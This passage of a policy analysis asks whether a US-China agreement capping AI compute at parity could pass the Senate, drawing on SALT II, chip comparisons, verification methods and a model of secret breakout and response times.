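The closest thing to Senate support for a parity deal is a letter that 17 Democrats sent Trump on 23 September. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led it, and IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) lists Elizabeth Warren, Maria Cantwell and Tammy Duckworth among the signatories. They asked for a formal agreement with China that would set standards for developing and testing advanced AI, and they urged Trump to consider a mutual pause. They also wanted technical means of checking compliance, and cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals could do this.

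The letter included no request for equal compute. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, quotes a passage about "protecting American safety and leadership in AI". A senator could sign that and later vote against an agreement that ended American leadership.

Other Democrats were more concerned with keeping China behind. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. At least 19 of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus signed a statement criticising him for loosening limits on chip sales, according to The Straits Times' *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance*. Ron Wyden of Oregon accused him of "giving away the store to China", as IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers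 US Senate clash* reported. Wyden was talking about trade, but critics could say the same of a compute ceiling.

Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would be the first to consider a treaty, are also divided. Those who issued a joint statement on Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 included Van Hollen and Duckworth, who later signed the letter seeking an agreement with China, and Coons, who had sponsored the resolution on American primacy. In 1979 the committee gave SALT II a friendlier hearing than the Armed Services Committee did, but a parity deal could not count on the same treatment.

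Republican opposition would be broader. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned in September that rushing to regulate AI at home would make the United States "lose the race to China". Steve Daines of Montana praised the summit with Xi and favours good relations with Beijing, but thought it "very important that we continue to lead". He added that the United States was ahead in the capabilities of advanced models but behind in putting AI to use. An opponent could use this to argue that equal compute would leave the United States weaker overall, which is much closer to the charge against SALT II than a complaint about a lost lead.

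Some Republicans do want action on safety. Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, told WFTV in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania who had just lost his seat, went further in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place" without international AI guardrails*. He wanted international rules because American companies would lose out if they accepted limits and their Chinese competitors did not. That is a good argument for binding both countries, but not for binding them to the same amount of compute.

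A parity deal could lose votes on the left as well. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in developing advanced systems. A ceiling high enough to win over senators who care about American leadership might let both countries build far more compute than they have now, and Sanders would have reason to object that the deal permits the race he wants to stop. Hatfield and McGovern raised the same objection to SALT II.

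Opposition would also depend on who proposed the deal. Trump has unusual influence over Republican legislators, and many of them would find it difficult to attack a ceiling he had negotiated as a surrender. A Democratic president would not have that protection. But the agreement would have to last beyond Trump's term, when he might no longer have that influence.

Polls are weak evidence of how the public would react to a parity deal. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred speed. The question was not about accepting equality with China. As with SALT II, people might favour an agreement in general and still turn against its terms.

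Local opposition to data centres might, however, add to support for a ceiling. KJZZ noted that voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unrestricted growth. But they complained about noise and pollution, and many might be just as happy to see the data centres go to another state.

### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

The number of senators needed to stop a deal would depend on its legal form.

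| Route | What it needs | What senators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of senators voting | 34 could defeat it if all 100 voted |
| Statute | Majorities in both chambers, the president's signature and normally 60 Senate votes to end debate | 41 could block it |
| Executive agreement without a vote | The president's own legal authority | They could pass a law against it, but would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto |

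Like SALT II, a compute treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027, which requires at least 51 seats because the Republican vice president breaks ties. If they have exactly 51 and all of them support the treaty, it would still need 16 Republicans. An ordinary bill, which needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, would need nine. Both would probably need more, because many Democrats have demanded that the United States stay ahead.

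An executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote that a treaty requires. President Barack Obama took a similar approach with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which his administration treated as a political commitment. The deal would have had no chance as a treaty. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two fewer than they needed, and the deal went into effect. But Trump abandoned it in 2018 without asking Congress, and China would know that a compute agreement made the same way could end with the next election.

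The president might not be free to choose this route. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires either a treaty or legislation before the United States can commit to limiting its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The Nixon administration sent the SALT I Interim Agreement to both chambers of Congress partly because of this requirement. Opponents of a compute deal would argue that the law applied because the armed forces use AI, although a commercial data centre is not an armament in the ordinary sense.

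A larger obstacle is that American companies own most of the compute. The missiles and bombers covered by SALT II belonged to the government, so Carter could have ordered the armed forces to dismantle them. A president who agreed to a compute ceiling would have to stop companies such as Microsoft and Google from installing chips they had already bought. Emergency powers might cover some of this, but the companies could sue, and a court might well want clearer authority from Congress.

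Even a ratified treaty might not be enforceable in American courts. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008 that some treaties bind the United States internationally without becoming domestic law. If the deal were such a treaty, Congress would have to pass a statute dividing the national ceiling among the companies, with penalties for those that exceeded their share. Opponents who could not find 34 Senate votes against the treaty would then get another chance, because 41 senators could filibuster the statute and a majority in the House could vote it down.

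## Would the complaint about unequal weapons apply to compute?

SALT II counted launchers, and its opponents objected that a Soviet launcher could hold a much bigger missile than an American one. A compute ceiling would raise the same problem, because Nvidia's best chip is many times as fast as Huawei's. But this time the United States has the advantage, so the complaint would come more naturally from Beijing. American opponents could still make it if the treaty used a unit that favoured China or left too much out of the count.

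### Choosing a unit

Inspectors could count chips much as satellites counted silos, but a count ignores what each chip can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, mentions three measures that allow for this. The first is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second is speed, in FLOP per second. The third, total processing performance, multiplies speed by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is handling. A chip works faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication keeps that extra speed from raising its score.

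Governments could also cap the electricity that AI data centres use, or memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Computing speed matters most for training a model, but bandwidth often matters more for generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

Even a chip's speed is ambiguous until the treaty specifies the length of the numbers used to measure it. The new Rubin chip is 1.8 times as fast as the previous generation's B300 when both use 16-bit numbers, and 3.9 times as fast when both use 8-bit numbers, according to specifications from Nvidia and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. A country that owned many Rubins would want the treaty to measure speed with 16-bit numbers, so that each chip took up less of its allowance.

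### Two chips compared

Suppose the United States fills its allowance with a million Rubins and China fills its own with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Nvidia lists the Rubin at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech on Huawei's plans, Xu (2025) promised one quadrillion operations and 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT, which was due in the last quarter of 2026.

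Power is harder to compare. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that a card built on a sister chip, the 950PR, draws 600 watts. The table assumes the same for the 950DT. Using this figure favours China in the comparison, because it excludes cooling and networking.

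| What the treaty makes equal | Chinese chips allowed | Chinese speed, as a share of American | Chinese memory bandwidth, as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 million | 6% | 21% |
| Power | 4.2 million | 24% | 87% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 million | 27% | 100% |
| 8-bit operations per second | 17.5 million | 100% | 365% |

If both countries had the same number of chips, China would have 6 per cent of American computing speed. That gap is wider than the eightfold difference in throw-weight between an SS-18 and a Minuteman III. Chinese critics could repeat Nitze's complaint almost word for word. They could add that American export controls kept them from buying the better chip, although this treaty would not forbid them to build one.

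If the deal gave both countries equal computing speed, American critics could object that China would have 3.6 times as much memory bandwidth, which it could use to run models for more people. But China would need 17.5 million Ascends to match the speed of the American allowance of a million Rubins. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about 320,000 of them 950DTs. Huawei's total output that year would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. A million Rubins are equivalent to nearly 9 million H100s, so Nvidia could supply the American allowance in five months, while Huawei would need ten years at its 2026 rate to supply as much computing power.

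The bandwidth complaint would therefore concern a right that China could not use for the rest of this decade. It might become more serious later. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic for China's memory makers, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, enough to reach that ceiling with one year's output.

A second ceiling, on bandwidth, would remove the complaint but create another. If both ceilings matched a million Rubins, China would reach the bandwidth limit with 4.8 million Ascends and have to stop at 27 per cent of American computing speed. Brown and Jackson had the same problem in 1979, when no single measure could make two differently built forces equal.

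Published specifications also exaggerate what Chinese chips can do. Huawei announced the 950PR at 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, but Tom's Hardware reported that the card Huawei built on it reached only 1.56 quadrillion. A treaty that used the announced figure would have counted capacity that China did not have. Chinese software is weaker too. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Beijing could therefore argue that a deal giving both sides equal computing speed on paper would still leave it behind. Testing sample chips could settle part of this, but the two governments would have to agree on whose software to use.

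### Better methods

A ceiling on chips does not limit how well engineers use them. Each year they find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, mainly by improving the model's design or the training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a lead of *t* years is equivalent to having *g*ᵗ times the compute. A six-month lead is therefore equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute if *g* is 3, and about 2.4 times if *g* is 6.

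Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress with much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at a factor of two to six a year, which would make a six-month lead worth between 1.4 and 2.4 times the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the rate from models' scores on 38 tests. Its central estimate was a factor of about six a year, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. At the top of that range, a six-month lead would be worth about seven times the compute.

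AI methods may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that they became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. In small training runs, the gain over the decade could have been only twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Google published the transformer in 2017, so everyone benefited. A country that kept a discovery of that size to itself could gain far more than the yearly averages suggest.

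This uncounted advantage in methods would probably favour the United States at first, whereas throw-weight favoured the Soviet Union. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the lead in models, which can also come from having more compute. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones and reports that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work it cites, calculated that this compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, half of which Chinese laboratories make up by training on the output of American models. On those figures, compute could explain the whole American lead. ChinaTalk's view is nonetheless that American laboratories are ahead in methods, since they can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers.

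Jackson's argument that an agreement cannot freeze technology applies to compute better than anything his allies said about heavy missiles. An equal compute ceiling would take away the American lead in chips and leave a lead in methods, which could also disappear. Methods spread through published research, staff who change jobs, theft, and the models themselves. If methods become three times as effective each year, and China cut its delay in adopting them from six months to one, the American advantage would fall from a factor of 1.7 to 1.1.

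Most of this would happen without a treaty, since Chinese laboratories already copy American methods. To blame the treaty, opponents would have to point to something it changed. They could say that a high ceiling would let China acquire enough compute to run as many experiments as American companies, which would weaken one of the main reasons to expect the United States to stay ahead in methods. This argument would be sound, but only if the deal also gave China access to American chips.

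The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research into methods that would make AI more capable, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, to detect violations. Missile accuracy was also hard to verify, but the Soviet Union had to test its missiles where American intelligence could observe them. A better training method may exist only as a few pages of code, and its inventor can test it on chips that the treaty allows. The two governments could ban such research, but each would be much less sure of the other's compliance than it would be with a limit on large numbers of chips.

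### What opponents would say the treaty left out

American critics would probably start with smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects 80,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026 to contain smuggled memory, and Chinese companies also obtain Nvidia chips illegally. But smuggling is a poor way to overtake the United States. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its domestic suppliers could provide, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That memory would be worth more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

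A better complaint would be that a treaty that counted chips by location would miss the capacity China rents abroad. The amounts seem small today, since ChinaTalk puts the American lead at sixteenfold even when it includes the compute that Chinese laboratories rent overseas. But a ceiling would give those laboratories a reason to rent more, which would make the gap in the rules more important.

Chinese critics would have more complaints. Moscow had wanted British and French submarines to count towards the American total, and Beijing could make the same demand about chips in allied countries. Nvidia is helping to launch a national AI data centre in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips. By the published specifications, it would be as fast as 481,000 Ascend 950DTs, about 50% more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the treaty counted only compute located in the United States and China,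 the United States could also encourage its companies to build in allied countries and rent the capacity back. Trump has said that he does not want them to build abroad, but a ceiling at home would give them more reason to do so.

The deal would not count factories either, and most of the important ones are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two of the memory makers are South Korean and the third is American. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

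American critics could fairly complain about electricity, since China generates more than twice as much as the United States. But China's less efficient chips would use up much of that advantage. A stock of Ascends that matched a million Rubins in speed would need at least four times as much power.

Together, the treaty's omissions would favour the United States for several years. An American senator could rightly complain that smuggling and rented capacity made the balance worse for the United States than the treaty showed, as critics rightly did about the Backfire. But counting everything else the treaty left out would usually make the American position look better.

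### Counting the chips

In 1979 the United States could easily count Soviet silos but had trouble learning what a new missile could do. AI chips are easier to assess but harder to count. Anyone with a sample can measure a chip's performance, but a chip fits in a suitcase and could be in any building with enough power.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would visit the declared sites to count them and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them. In a more advanced version, chips would prove their location by answering signals from servers around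 the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. That would require better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The hardest part would be finding the chips that a country did not declare on the first day. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and governments with satellites and spies could do better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner.

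How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. If each chip achieved half that rate in practice, 10,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the maximum in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about 28 hours. One undetected site could therefore break a limit on training runs many times over. The 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored sites would need about two years for the same run.

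Hidden sites would matter much less under an equal ceiling on total compute. Suppose the ceiling were a million Rubins, or nearly 9 million H100s. If China were already at the ceiling, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would put it over by about a tenth of one per cent. To exceed the ceiling by 10 per cent, China would have to hide nearly 90 such sites and fill them with as much compute as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. It would also have to keep factory records, power supplies and employees from revealing the sites. Inspectors could miss a few sites and still give Washington good reason to believe that China was not far over the ceiling, which was all that Carter claimed for verification in 1979.

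A limit on training runs would also require inspectors to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre logs its work and inspectors rerun a sample of that work to check the log. Both governments would have to trust the computers that did the checking, and most of the techniques need years of development.

Closer inspection would also put the American lead in methods at risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and American companies would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors examine their training code. Inspectors who only counted chips would need to see much less. This is a strong practical argument for capping total compute, even though such a cap would do less to limit AI capabilities.

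### Terms that would change the argument

The heavy-missile charge would be weak in Washington as long as the United States had the better chips and the factories to make them. Opponents would have a stronger argument in Jackson's point about technology, which the treaty could not address by choosing a different unit. The treaty could in principle lower its compute ceiling as methods improved. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, both countries would have to shut down two-thirds of their remaining compute every year to keep their models' capability from rising, and neither would agree to that.

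A short treaty with regular reviews would be more realistic. If the American lead in methods disappeared within two years, the United States would not be bound for ten. This would not have satisfied Rowny, who thought concessions set precedents even in temporary agreements. The United States could reduce the risk by keeping its chip export controls outside the treaty, so that China would have to reach the ceiling with its own chips. Beijing would then have the stronger complaint about unequal rights and might refuse to sign.

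The omissions are easier to deal with. The treaty could count rented compute toward the customer's country instead of the owner's, if cloud companies had to identify their large customers. China would probably ask for a similar rule on allied compute, limiting how much American companies could own or rent abroad. American negotiators resisted such demands in the SALT talks, but they would have less reason to resist one that covered only American companies. Japan's own data centres would remain outside the count, as British and French submarines did under SALT II.

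## Would a compute deal open a window of vulnerability?

A country that broke a compute agreement would not destroy any of the other side's chips, so Nitze's scenario could not simply be repeated. But opponents could still argue that equal ceilings would lead to a few dangerous years in which China had nearly caught up and could jump ahead. Their argument would need four premises:

1. Parity would let China close most of the American lead.
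2. By breaking the limits secretly or suddenly, China could then gain a decisive lead.
3. The United States could not respond in time.
4. China would use its lead against the United States.

### How much of the lead would go

Epoch AI found that American companies had built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China's lag, then six or seven months, would be 13 or 14 if it could not follow American work. Following includes training a model on the output of a better one (distillation), buying training data months later at a much lower price, and stealing secrets. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who similarly thought that the gap could almost double without distillation.

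The true gap may be a little wider. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for a time, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The larger estimate relies on the American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute. If each doubling of that advantage adds the same amount to the lead, it adds a little over three months. Reducing the advantage to fourfold would then remove about half of that lead, and parity would leave only whatever lead came from better methods.

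The first premise therefore holds if China can fill its allowance, but China still depends heavily on foreign chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China rented nearly a quarter of its compute remotely and got another fifth from smuggled chips. Washington has since tightened its controls. The Chinese memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it produces. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that China's lag could grow to nine months.

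A parity deal would therefore be unlikely to open a window soon unless it lifted these controls.

### Gan's model of a breakout

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke an agreement. He assumed a pause in which both countries stop making their models more capable but keep doing safety research and adding compute. One country is six months ahead of the other.

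The follower can advance through its own research or by absorbing what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower catches up. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a halted leader is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2 per cent, T is 12 months, twice the original lag. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up, and a δ of 10.6 per cent gives the same 12.0 months.

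A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Gan also excluded diffusion from this case, so a follower that could still learn from the leader would catch up even faster. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the time available, so it rises by a factor of about 2.7.

The table shows the cases in between. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so we can calculate the follower's share of compute.

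| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Catch-up time after two years | Monitoring needed at the start (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 1.0 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | 2.0 |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | 2.7 |

Source: Gan; the first and last columns are derived from his figures. The last two rows assume no diffusion.

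China already has more compute than the follower in the first row, with estimates ranging from about 6 to 20 per cent of the US total. If compute were the only difference, the United States would now have seven and a half to nine months to respond. Parity would roughly halve that time and require about twice as much monitoring.

During a pause, the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. Gan compared the cost of monitoring with what each country would gain from cooperating. In his main example, an agreement is worth its cost until month 18.9, when the response time drops below 6.89 months. If the two countries have equal compute, an agreement is never worth starting unless monitoring costs about half as much.

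Deterrence in this model is also weaker than a senator might expect. At the start of the main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to leave a cheater worse off on average. A government that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding.

Gan says the numbers in the calibration illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do. Several, including the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "Plan A" proposes a five-year pause by the United States and China. Gan fitted the model to match that catch-up time, so the 12.0 months is an assumption. The 4.4 months is a result, but it depends on the same assumptions about how AI research works.

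A compute ceiling also differs from a pause in ways that mostly help the United States. American companies would keep improving their models, so China would have to catch up with models that were still getting better. Once both countries reached the ceiling, their compute would stop growing and, in Gan's model, the response time would stop shrinking. The risky period would come before that, if American compute were already at the ceiling and China's were still rising.

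### Whether a lead would compound

Unlike a lead in missiles, a lead in AI might help a country build its next system, because AI systems can do AI research. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models are speeding up their own research.

Gan's model assumes a strong effect of this kind. It covers the progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, during which research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute. Without a pause, the first half of this progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. By Gan's formula, a country six months behind would have made only 29 per cent of the progress when the leader finished, so a delay that looks small today could be decisive.

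There is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI reports that its index of the best models has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate for models that do not reason step by step is only 6 points a year, so progress did speed up, but the cause was a new training method that several rival laboratories soon copied. Epoch AI also notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release.

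If leads in AI already compounded strongly, China's lag should have grown steadily since 2023, and most measurements show it has not. But AI systems did only part of the research in those years, so their contribution could grow. Rivals also copied products they could use or read about. A government that had secretly broken an agreement would have good reason to hide its new model, which would make copying much slower.

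Overtaking the leader might not be decisive either. In Gan's main example, the follower breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower gets ahead, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower can no longer learn from the leader once it is in front, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's.

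ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to have had a similar worry. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to surpass them.

Parity would weaken that protection. A follower with equal compute and equally good researchers would progress as fast as the leader, so it could keep any lead it gained. This is the best argument for the second premise and a reason to take seriously Anthropic's warning against a "neck-and-neck" race. Anthropic wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by 2028.

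### What the United States could still do

The attack Nitze imagined would have destroyed most American ICBMs, whereas a Chinese breakout would leave the United States with all its chips, researchers and models. The United States could then resume work or exceed the ceiling itself.

The United States would also be better placed to expand than it was in 1979, because Nvidia's chips provide far more computing power each year than Huawei's. If both countries abandoned the limits and export controls remained, the United States could soon be far ahead again.

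Opponents could answer that most of these chips are made in Taiwan, which China might blockade or attack. That danger exists without a deal, but it would matter more if the United States had given up its lead and was relying on production to restore it.

A breakout would also take China some time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. China could break out sooner if it had prepared hidden sites, but it would need a great many to gain a large advantage in total compute.

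It is harder to know whether a president would choose to respond. Nitze doubted that a president would retaliate if that meant losing American cities, and a president who believed an all-out AI race could be catastrophic might hesitate for a similar reason.

Gan's results support this worry. He tested the agreement with the AI Futures Project's assumptions, under which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With a race that dangerous, a leader that discovered a breakout at the start of the pause would still prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to resume becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

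A Chinese government that shared this fear would have less reason to start a race. The danger would be greatest if Beijing thought a race was much safer than Washington did, just as Nitze's scenario required Soviet leaders to fear nuclear war less than Americans did.

### Whether China would exploit a lead

Beijing rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and state media called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, argued that China takes the risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view might resent an unequal agreement but sign an equal one.

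The Chinese government has also slowed its own industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote new rules. But most compliance work since then has concerned political content and censorship, so this is better evidence that Beijing can restrain its companies than that it would do so for safety.

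None of this shows what Chinese leaders would do with a decisive lead. Opponents could reasonably say that even a small chance of coercion would be too much if the lead were permanent. But the United States would still have its nuclear weapons. Even with a lead on coding and mathematics tests, China could coerce it in the way Nitze feared only if Chinese AI could find American submarines or block their missiles, or if China could do great damage without provoking a nuclear response.

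### Figures that would make the danger look worse

Exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile accuracy made the window of vulnerability seem closer than it was. Some estimates of Chinese AI could have the same effect, because they make China look almost level with the United States.

Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7 per cent in March. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. These are differences in test scores, so they do not show how long China would need to catch up. When the best models approach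 the maximum score on a test, the difference between their scores shrinks even if the weaker country is not catching up.

Estimates in months are more useful but still vary. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that China's best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one leading Chinese model lagged by eight months and said the gap was widening. The Decoder said CAISI probably had a political agenda and noted that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap.

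A single model can also distort how close China appears to be. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, prompting Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A Senate vote on a compute deal might have gone differently in July than in September.

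Estimates of Chinese compute could cause even more alarm, because nobody can count smuggled and rented chips precisely. A pessimist could double the estimates for both. If those chips make up about 45 per cent of the Chinese total, this would reduce a sixteenfold American advantage to elevenfold. The error would have to be far larger to put China close to parity.

Outsiders can test any AI model that a Chinese company releases, whereas they could not test a Soviet missile in 1979. CAISI's private tests found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested, and was closer to the older GPT-5 than to the models DeepSeek compared it with. Independent tests like these can correct a claim within weeks instead of decades.

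Tests of public models cannot detect a secret one, though, and an agreement would make secrecy more valuable. Inspectors could partly fill this gap by counting chips and testing unreleased models. Scher and Thiergart suggest running these tests on secure hardware that accepts only software both sides have approved. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough and that methods for testing models are still immature.

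Any outside panel reviewing the estimates would have to publish its methods and as much of its data as possible, so that people who disagreed could check the result. Outside review alone would not be enough, since Team B was also a panel of outsiders. In Gan's model, the response time can shrink while the gap between AI models stays the same, which suggests that the reviewers should also watch compute at least as closely as test scores.

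### Terms for staging, leaving and resuming

A treaty could reduce the danger by moving to parity in stages. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, after which a new international organisation would set the conditions for raising the limits. His agreement would limit the compute used to train a model, but a parity deal could use a similar rule. China's ceiling might rise towards the American one only after inspectors had confirmed its declared stock and shown that they could detect a violation of a given size. The monitoring would then be in place before the United States lost much of its response time.

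Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, based on the fastest anyone has built a major data centre. SALT II required six months. Four months would be reasonable if China openly announced that it was leaving, because the United States could use the time to prepare, but it would be far too long after a secret breakout. If China could catch up in 4.4 months and the United States had to wait four before responding, the United States would have less than two weeks left. The treaty should allow a country to suspend its obligations immediately once it has good evidence of a serious violation.

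The right to resume would be of little use if American companies needed months to restart. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in restarting shortens the life of a workable agreement from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. If a ceiling required the United States to switch off chips, it could store them under inspection instead of destroying them. But a large reserve would make an American breakout easier, so China would probably insist on the same right and on close monitoring of both stockpiles.

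Gan found that joint safety commitments could also help. If inspectors verified that both countries were doing the same amount of safety research, cooperation would be safer and cheating less tempting, so the agreement in his example would last until month 25.5.

Opponents could still doubt that a president would use any of these rights, because the evidence of a violation might be ambiguous and suspending the treaty could end it. A clause allowing a smaller response could help. If inspectors found that China was 10 per cent above its ceiling, for example, the American ceiling could automatically rise by 10 per cent while the rest of the treaty stayed in force. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a similar "escalator" clause, which let its members build more warships if a country outside the limits built enough to threaten them.
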